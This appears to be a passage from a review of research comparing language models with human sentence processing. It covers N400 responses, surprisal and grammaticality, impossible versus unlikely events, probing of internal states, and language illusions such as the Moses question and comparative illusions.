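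Whether BERT's response to negation resembles that of people depends on the human measure used. People know that "A robin is not a bird" is false, so BERT failed as a model of understanding. But their N400 at "bird" is no larger than in the true sentence "A robin is a bird", so BERT's failure resembles the brain response. A model that took full account of "not" would give "bird" a low probability and predict a larger N400, which Fischler and colleagues did not find. Negation does sometimes affect the N400. Michaelov and colleagues cite a later experiment in which "crops" produced a slightly larger N400 in "Farmers rarely grow crops" than in "Farmers often grow crops".

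GPT-2 is also weak on role reversals. In Li and Futrell's simulation, which used the same waitress sentences, GPT-2 underestimated how much less expected "served" is when the customer does the serving. This apparently caused the simulation to predict an N400 that people did not show.

In 2023 Namrata Shivagunde and colleagues used GPT-3 to expand Ettinger's role-reversal and negation tests from 44 and 18 pairs of sentences to 750 pairs each. The 22 models they tested scored 20 to 57 per cent lower on the expanded sets than on the originals. BERT, however, was more sensitive to negation than the small set had suggested, so 18 pairs were evidently too few for firm conclusions. GPT-3 solved only 24.6 per cent of the role-reversal items, although it had generated them. It dates from 2020, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

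### Can layers stand in for milliseconds?

A language model passes every word through the same number of layers, whether or not it makes sense, so it has no reaction time to compare with the N400. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, instead asked at which layer an anomaly becomes detectable. They tested Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,520 sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight".

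At each layer, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou averaged all the numbers in the model's states for the sentence and trained a classifier on that average to separate sensible from senseless sentences. The classifier performed reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30, and best in layer 22, where it would rank a random senseless sentence above a random sensible one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They see a parallel with theories in which people evaluate meaning only after analysing the syntax.

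Reducing a sentence to a single average dilutes any signal from the last word, because only that word differs within a pair and a left-to-right model has identical states for all the earlier words. A classifier that used the full state of "sunlight" might succeed in much earlier layers. The other measure, the number of dimensions over which the states vary, already differed between the two kinds of sentence in layers 1 to 6. But that difference may only reflect the use of different words as endings, not whether the sentences made sense. The classifier has the same problem, since it may have learned partly that words like "sunlight" and "gravity" belong to the senseless set. The sentences also contained no grammatical errors, so the experiment cannot show that Phi-2 resolves syntax first.

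Even a more precise measurement would not convert layers into milliseconds. Layer 22 is two thirds of the way through Phi-2, but 400 milliseconds has no equivalent position in the brain's processing, because signals also travel backwards and the processing of one word overlaps with the next. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou call the translation from depth to time indirect and recommend comparing layers with brain recordings for the same sentences. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* takes a step towards this by finding that later layers fit the N400 better.

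The order of layers in a model could reasonably correspond to the order of events in the brain. Sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring the kids" would make a good test, because they separate the N400 from the P600. If the two orders correspond, the layers that best predict the N400 should come before those that best predict the P600 in models with different numbers of layers.

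## Can language models tell the impossible from the unlikely and the ungrammatical?

A language model gives each sentence a single probability, but people find different kinds of fault with sentences. A sentence may describe something rare or something that cannot happen, it may make no sense, or it may break the grammar. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote sets of phrases that differ only in their endings and cover all four cases. One set begins "chilling a drink using":

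- "snow" is unusual, but it would work;
- "fire" is impossible, because fire heats things;
- "yesterday" makes no sense, because a day is not a thing that anyone could use;
- "onto" is ungrammatical.

All four are less likely endings than "ice", but a low probability doesn't show which fault caused it. Rare words also lower the probability of a good sentence, and a common mistake can be quite probable. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people almost certainly produce the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" more often than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

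### How people sort the endings

Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked 149 people to label phrases from 70 such sets as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. Another 50 people rated each event's likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100. Neither group saw the ungrammatical endings. The table gives averages for each type of ending.

| Example | Intended label | Answers with that label | Likelihood rating |
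|---|---|---|---|
| ice | Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| snow | Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| fire | Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| yesterday | Nonsense | 83% | 4.2 |

Guessing would match the intended label 25 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. For instance, people called 36 per cent of the improbable phrases probable and 24 per cent of the impossible ones nonsense. Earlier experiments also found degrees within a category. People judge levitating a rock with the mind to be harder than levitating a feather, although both are impossible.

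The likelihood ratings for impossible and nonsensical events did not differ significantly, so people cannot have told them apart by rated likelihood alone. They may treat nonsense as a different kind of error, much as a program that calculates square roots rejects the word "dog" without calculating anything. Or their sense of likelihood near zero may be finer than a slider can record.

The researchers then measured the surprisal of the endings in five neural models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In every model, average surprisal was lowest for the probable endings, then rose for the improbable, impossible, nonsensical and ungrammatical ones, in that order. Word frequency cannot explain this order, because the nonsensical and ungrammatical endings were more common in text than the others. A model based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens could separate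 only the ungrammatical endings from the nonsensical ones.

Surprisal alone can therefore rank the categories correctly on average, at least when the endings follow the same words. But it varied widely within the impossible and nonsensical categories, so it doesn't reliably identify the category of a single ending.

### Grammar without sense, and events without grammar errors

In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks could follow grammar without help from meaning. They took Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which a word has to agree in number with another some distance away, and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. This produced sentences like "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". A network passed if it gave the correct form, here "sleep", a higher probability than "sleeps".

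The networks usually chose the correct form, though less often than in the original sentences, and in Italian they came close to human accuracy. One of them was the Wikipedia network that researchers later tested on garden-path sentences. The networks' accuracy weakens Chomsky's claim that a statistical model must reject nonsensical sentences and ungrammatical ones on the same grounds. But the test compares two versions of one sentence, so it doesn't require a network to give a nonsensical but grammatical sentence a higher probability than a sensible one with a grammatical mistake.

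In a 2023 study, Carina Kauf and colleagues tested models on pairs of grammatical sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other an impossible or unlikely one. Models generally gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than the impossible "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently gave "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but possible. Each pair contains the same words, so word frequency cannot explain the difference in probability.

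This looks like better knowledge of what is possible than of what is likely. However, the teacher's purchase is also an ordinary event, so a model could succeed by preferring familiar events without distinguishing the impossible from the strange. The unlikely events may also have been less clear-cut. Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that their models did separate probable from improbable endings. They note that their sentences depend on physical facts, while many of Kauf's depend on social ones. A boy tutoring his nanny, for example, is easier to imagine than someone routinely chilling drinks with snow.

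### When the possible event is a strange one

To separate possibility from familiarity, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared impossible events with unusual possible ones. They also varied how closely the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
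|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

They tested 35 models that had not been further trained as chat assistants. Each English comparison used 154 pairs of sentences, and a model was correct on a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. They also tested a smaller group of models on a Mandarin version of the harder tests, with 57 pairs per comparison.

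The models could tell typical events from impossible ones, but their accuracy fell when the impossible word was related to the context. It also fell when the possible event was unusual, and further when the possible word was unrelated to the context. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model scored at or below chance in both languages. Larger models were no better on this comparison, and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters did not rise above chance on the English version at any stage of training, although they improved on the other comparisons.

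In the hardest comparison, typicality does not help and relatedness favours the wrong answer. The low scores therefore show how strongly relatedness affects a model's probabilities, but not that the model lacks information about what is possible. Word frequency also affected the scores, and the researchers describe it as a possible confound. The study tested only one kind of impossible sentence, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do.

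Brain responses show that people also process a word more easily when it is related to its context, even if the sentence makes no sense. But people can still judge afterwards that medication cannot discover anything. A model's raw probabilities don't include a separate judgement of this kind.

### Which error is the most surprising?

If a model's probabilities directly reflected grammar, ungrammatical sentences should produce a higher surprisal than sentences that are merely odd. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested this with 50 sets of sentences. One begins "John was craving a glass of" and continues in five ways:

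- "cold water", the control;
- "cold beer", a less common phrase;
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical;
- "cold tears", which is odd, although tears are drinkable;
- "cold laptops", which breaks the requirement that a glass should hold something drinkable.

They compared the surprisal of each whole sentence with that of the control. The revised version of the study covers eight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Sentences like "cold beer" did not differ reliably from the control, while all three kinds of faulty or odd sentence were more surprising. Sentences like "cold laptops" were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in every model. Sentences like "cold tears" were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more surprising in the eighth.

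Leivada and colleagues conclude that high surprisal cannot identify a sentence as ungrammatical. They argue that earlier studies made surprisal look like a measure of grammar because their test sentences contained only grammatical errors.

The first conclusion is sound, but the ranking of the errors depends on the choice of examples. The severity of swapping a noun and adjective can't be compared on a common scale with that of treating laptops as something to drink. "Water cold" uses the same words as the control in a different order, while "cold laptops" adds a word that hardly ever follows "a glass of cold". Scrambling the words more severely might have reversed the ranking.

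### What a matched pair can reveal

In reply to such criticism, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that probability was never supposed to equal grammaticality. In their account, a writer first has a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a sentence reflects both steps. In simplified form:

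surprisal(sentence) ≈ surprisal(message) + cost of any grammatical errors

Suppose that the message behind "He went to the store himself" has a surprisal of 20 bits, that replacing "he" with the rare name "Cordelia" adds 12 bits, and that a grammatical error costs 8. These invented numbers give:

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| He went to the store himself | yes | 20 bits |
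| He went to the store herself | no | 28 bits |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | yes | 32 bits |
| Cordelia went to the store himself | no | 40 bits |

The second sentence is less surprising than the third, although only the third is grammatical. But when a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence express the same message, the message contributes equally to both, so their surprisals always differ by the 8 bits that the error adds. In a real example from GPT-2, the grammatical "The moons emerge" is more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

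No probability cut-off could separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So if a model gives an ungrammatical sentence any probability above zero, some grammatical sentences must be less probable than it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. As predicted, when the grammatical sentence in a pair had a high probability, the ungrammatical one tended to as well. When the two sentences had similar meanings, the difference in their log probabilities also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them. The English models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher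 than a random ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after adjustments for length or word frequency.

On this account, the results of Leivada and colleagues are unsurprising, because "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses a very improbable message. The account also helps explain how models can write almost entirely grammatical text even though the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap. At each step, a model only has to choose among continuations of the same beginning, which is close to a matched comparison.

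Leivada and colleagues object that an experimenter who pairs sentences already knows that grammar is the only thing wrong with the worse one. A model could pass such tests with only a general sensitivity to unusual wording. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. To answer this objection, researchers need evidence that a model represents grammaticality separately from everything else that makes a sentence improbable.

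### Asking the model or looking inside it

A model asked directly whether a single sentence is grammatical needs to know what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions, as well as the grammar itself. Wang and colleagues gave six models some worked examples and asked whether further sentences were acceptable. The answers were less accurate than those of a simple classifier trained on the same models' internal states. The models had at most nine billion parameters and no training as assistants, so this result is weak evidence about the much stronger chat models now in use.

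To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They tested it on examples written by linguists, including the matched pairs of BLiMP. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the classifier chose the grammatical sentence in a pair about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when sentences were judged by their probability. The gap was wider for unpaired sentences, at about 76 per cent compared with 60.

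The classifier did worse than probability at choosing between sensible and implausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A general detector of odd sentences should have done well on both kinds of test. The internal states therefore contain information about grammar that the model's probabilities mix with other things.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this separation more strictly in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's states for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The classifier labels a new sentence according to which side of the midpoint it falls on along this direction. Three results count against the idea that the direction only measures probability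 or oddness:

- The researchers built some classifiers from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the direction measured probability, these classifiers should have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.
- Accuracy fell by only about one point on average when every test sentence, grammatical or not, was also implausible.
- There was no signal at the word before a grammatical error, but one appeared at the error itself.

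The separation was incomplete. About 11 per cent of the grammar classifiers also picked up differences in plausibility, truth or similar properties, while 56 per cent worked on other kinds of grammatical error. The signal was also weak in small models. Classifiers built from linguists' examples worked on 13 per cent of the BLiMP datasets in the smallest model and 94 per cent in the largest. To count as working, a classifier only had to be reliably more accurate than one with shuffled labels, by at least five points. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful classifiers averaged 67 per cent accuracy on English sentences, where guessing would score 50.

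A similar method helps with impossible events. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the phrases from *Shades of Zero* to find directions in models' internal states that separate probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. They tested these directions on other sentences, including pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope" in place of "traveler". These pairs come from the same human experiment as the English sentences that misled all 35 models. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions classified events at least as well as probability did, and they kept their advantage on the misleading pairs. The directions also reflected graded human judgements, since people disagreed most about events that fell between the categories in the model's states.

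The reply to the critics is therefore partly right. Larger models do represent distinctions that their probabilities do not show, but the new evidence comes from internal states rather than from direct questions. It also relies on classifiers trained on labelled examples, and such classifiers can find information that a model never uses. Lepori and colleagues report some preliminary success in using their directions to steer what models write. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes an internal signal that predicts whether a model will classify a sentence as coherent, but does not call the signal a concept, for lack of evidence that it helps cause the judgement.

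In many theories, a sentence is ungrammatical because it has no complete parse. Li and Kim also have not yet shown that a model separates ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones for that reason. Researchers could test this by checking whether the parse trees they decode from a model's states break down in the same sentences.

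## Do language models miss the anomalies that people miss?

People sometimes overlook an error in a sentence. These errors are a better test of whether a language model processes sentences as people do than errors that everyone notices, because a system that applied the rules of English and knew the relevant facts would catch both kinds. A model that misses the same errors as people may do so for the same reason, and a model that notices them probably works differently. But a model can also miss an error for other reasons. For example, if it has never learned who built the Ark, it cannot notice that a question names the wrong man.

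### Moses and the Ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. Erickson and Mattson, who first studied this Moses illusion in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still answered 52.3 per cent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the facts. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses in the question.

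People who miss an anomaly might just be polite or careless. To test this, in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave students a choice of answers that always included "can't say", the correct answer to a faulty question. The students still chose answers like "two" for 49 per cent of the faulty questions. Ignorance probably explains some of these errors, since similar students knew the relevant fact only about 70 per cent of the time. But the illusion shrank only slightly in later experiments where people could win or lose money. One explanation that fits these results is partial matching, in which people compare the question only roughly with what they remember, and so accept Moses because he is similar enough to Noah.

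Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested language models on 50 new questions with false assumptions, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" The last version of GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in 72 per cent of them, although it had the knowledge to spot every one. Adding an instruction to check for false assumptions cut this to 32 per cent. ChatGPT accepted 16 per cent and GPT-4 accepted 8 per cent.

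Like people, GPT-3 thus failed to use the knowledge it had. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that it had learned to continue a conversation smoothly, since people seldom reply to a question by challenging it. This explanation differs from partial matching, which the whale question doesn't test because it contains no name that is nearly right.

### Head injuries and trips to Russia

In 1979 Peter Wason and Shuli Reich published the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. Its literal meaning is the opposite, as a comparison with "No missile is too small to be banned" shows:

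1. A missile that is "too small to be banned" is so small that we should not ban it.
2. If no missile is that small, we should ban them all.
3. A head injury that is "too trivial to be ignored" is so trivial that we should not ignore it.
4. If no head injury is that trivial, we should ignore them all.

The third step is already strange, because triviality is normally a reason to ignore something. Fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted the sentence correctly, and people often resist the literal meaning even after it is explained to them. In Amouyal and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 gave the literal answer far more often than people did.

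"More people have been to Russia than I have" also seems fine at first. "More people" calls for a comparison between two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't provide the second number, as "than teachers have" does in "More students have been to Russia than teachers have". Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) collected ratings from 494 people for *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*. Participants rated sentences ending in "than I have" as acceptable as the meaningful "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", though that control is a little awkward. The illusion was much weaker with "than the teacher has".

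They then asked 199 other people to correct such sentences with as few changes as possible. At least half of the corrections turned the sentence into a comparison of how often people had done something, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have". The instructions had mentioned that "more" can compare frequencies, which may have encouraged such corrections.

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023), tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both illusions and on a third involving "ever". "Ever" normally needs a negative in the right place, as in "No hunter will ever shoot a bear". When people judge quickly, they tend to accept it even if the only negative is inside a relative clause, where it doesn't count. The researchers measured the surprisal of one critical word and the perplexity of the whole sentence for each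 model, which gave eight results per illusion. A result counted as human-like if the sentence that misleads people scored better than a plainly bad control.

| Sentence that misleads people | Plainly bad control | Human-like results |
|---|---|---|
| More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have. | Many teenagers have installed Tiktok more than I have. | 2 of 8 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 2 of 8 |
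| The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear. | The hunter who the villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear. | 4 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that syntactic illusions trick models more easily than semantic ones, but the evidence is weak. All four human-like results for "ever" came from surprisal and none from perplexity. The TikTok sentences also differ from their control in several words, which makes that comparison less exact.

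The models' mistake with "ever" probably had a different cause from people's. A "never" inside the relative clause also lowered the surprisal of "ever" in all four models, but it doesn't mislead people. The models may have learned mainly that "ever" tends to follow negative words. Their resistance to the head-injury illusion also doesn't show that they had computed the literal meaning, because they ranked related sentences ending in "too trivial to not be ignored" in the wrong order.

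### A verb that nobody misses

"The apartment that the maid who the agency sent cleaned was spotless" is grammatical but very hard to follow. It has three subjects (the apartment, the maid and the agency), so it needs three verbs. Without "cleaned", the maid has no verb, yet English speakers often find the sentence just as acceptable or better. Gibson and Thomas confirmed this experimentally in 1999 and proposed that readers forget one of the expected verbs because they cannot keep all three in memory.

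The illusion depends on the speaker's language as well as on memory. German and Dutch speakers are less prone to it, probably because their languages often put several verbs together at the end of a clause. Pañeda and Lago (2024), in *The Missing VP Illusion in Spanish*, cite work on neural networks whose surprisals reproduce this difference between languages. That work shows that word statistics alone can produce the illusion, though some of the networks had learned only miniature artificial languages. Pañeda and Lago's own experiments showed that Spanish speakers experience the illusion too, and that its strength depends on how many verbs come in a row. Scores on a memory test did not predict who was susceptible.

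Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, combined statistics with memory. Their model randomly loses some of the earlier words, especially common and distant ones, and uses GPT-2's probabilities to work out what they might have been. A reader who loses "that" from "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" may reconstruct it as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient". The reconstruction is already a complete sentence, so the reader no longer expects another verb, such as "was". The model averages over the possible contexts *c*:

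surprisal(word) = −log₂ Σ P(word | c) × P(c | what remains in memory)

Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.5 in the true context and 0.01 in the false one. If the reader gives the true context a weight of 0.4, the surprisal is −log₂(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 2.3 bits. If the weight is 0.9, the surprisal falls to 1.1 bits. The weight should be higher if the sentence begins with "The fact", because "that" follows "fact" about 70 per cent of the time but follows "report" only 0.7 per cent of the time.

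Hahn and colleagues tested this with 100 people in a maze task. In the embedded sentences, people responded to the last verb 166 milliseconds faster after "fact" than after "report". GPT-2's ordinary surprisal did not predict this speedup. The new model did, but only if it left out enough words. When it kept an average of 17 or more, it behaved much like ordinary surprisal.

The "ever" illusion may have a similar cause. In *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, Zhang and Gibson (2026) proposed that readers sometimes swap two similar words in memory. "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" is ungrammatical, but swapping "many" and "few" makes it grammatical. People with unlimited time rated this sentence above an ungrammatical control. They did not do so for "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment",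 where "the" and "no" are less alike than "many" and "few".

### Famous sentences in the training text

The Moses question and the sentences about head injuries and Russia are standard examples, and texts that quote them often explain the trick. A model may therefore have learned the explanation without being able to work it out, or it may have learned the usual wrong answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) mentions that early or small models often answered "two" to the Moses question and interprets this as matching a learned pattern, but one famous question cannot show whether the pattern extends to new questions.

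Even less famous test sentences can end up in a model's training data. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, asked ChatGPT-4 and 80 people whether 40 sentences were grammatical, including comparative, missing-verb and "ever" sentences. ChatGPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time and people 76 per cent. It did better only on the grammatical sentences, so it was no better than people at noticing the errors. The researchers had already put the sentences online when they tested ChatGPT-4, and they acknowledge that the sentences may have been in its training data.

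New items avoid this problem. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote Hagendorff and Fabi's items, and Zhang and Gibson created a new form of the "ever" illusion. But a model can still recognise a familiar type of trick in new wording. When Hagendorff and Fabi gave GPT-3 solved examples before each task, its accuracy rose to 77.5 per cent across the illusions and some similarly deceptive maths puzzles, close to ChatGPT's 79.5 per cent without examples. A model trained on many trick questions may do well for the same reason. Mixing new items with ordinary questions would at least make the trick less obvious.

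### "Again" and "too" in Dutch

Some errors that people overlook involve several sentences. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories from earlier experiments with people. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong if she ate a pear the first time, but readers may overlook the error if the story also mentions an apple that she did not eat. Researchers call this effect a coherence illusion. The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, of phrases like "an apple" for GEITje, a Dutch model with seven billion parameters, and a small Dutch version of GPT-Neo.

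| Megan ate | She did not eat | Is "again" correct? | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

All ten models produced this order, with the mention of an uneaten apple making the wrong "again" less surprising. The same happened with "too", as in a story where Roxanne is a businesswoman and Siem is not a businessman, but an acquaintance is "also a businessman". People's eye movements clearly show the illusion, because they read the wrong continuation faster when a matching word has appeared. They rate such stories as more acceptable only in some experiments, so easier reading does not always mean they have missed the error.

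Surprisal predicted how long people looked at the critical words. When GEITje's surprisal rose by one standard deviation, people spent about 4 per cent longer on their first visit to these words in one "again" experiment and about 9 per cent longer in another. But when the regression models also included which of the two fruits matched, GEITje's surprisal no longer predicted reading of these words in the first experiment, and in the second it predicted only the time on the first visit. GEITje's surprisal therefore predicted reading times mostly because it ranked the four versions correctly. Takmaz and colleagues estimated the effect of surprisal from these same stories, so their study, unlike the garden-path studies, does not test whether surprisal predicts the right amount of slowing.

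Repetition could explain part of the effect, since language models tend to give a word a higher probability once it has appeared, but it cannot explain all of GEITje's results. "Apple" appears once before "again" in both middle rows of the table, yet GEITje's surprisal was much lower when Megan had eaten it. This difference was smaller for GPT-Neo, and almost absent in the second experiment. Repetition might also explain some of the faster reading in people.

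### Which explanations could apply to a model?

Shallow processing explains the Moses illusion well in people, but a Transformer cannot skim, because it puts every word through the same layers. It can still answer from loose associations even when it has the relevant fact, as GPT-3 did, and further reasoning can correct the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote much longer reasoning about comparative illusions, which people tend to accept at first glance, than about control sentences. The length alone does not show whether R1 found the error.

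The comparative illusion fits the noisy-channel account, in which readers correct what they take to be a slip. For this illusion, Zhang and colleagues used language models to estimate the probability of each plausible correction, and combined this with how few changes the correction required. The combined measure helped predict how acceptable people found each sentence. The account describes what readers infer but not how they infer it, so it could also apply to a model. Larger models tend to continue a sentence as though a contradictory word were a typing error. Researchers could give models the same correction task as the 199 people and compare the two sets of corrections.

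Forgetting is the hardest explanation to apply to a Transformer, which keeps its states for all earlier words in its context. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that neither more time nor more working memory should change how current models handle doubly embedded sentences. The claim about time is too strong, because Amouyal and colleagues found that reasoning improved a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on such sentences by 33 points.

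Memory can also fail when nothing has been forgotten. *An interference account of the missing-VP effect* (Häussler and Bader, 2015) argues that readers retrieve the wrong part of the sentence and attach a verb to the wrong clause. A Transformer's attention also selects earlier words partly by similarity, so it could make a comparable mistake. Zhang and Gibson's sentences could test this. If similar words interfere with each other in a model, misplaced negatives should make "ever" less surprising when the sentence contains "many" and "few" than when it contains "the" and "no".
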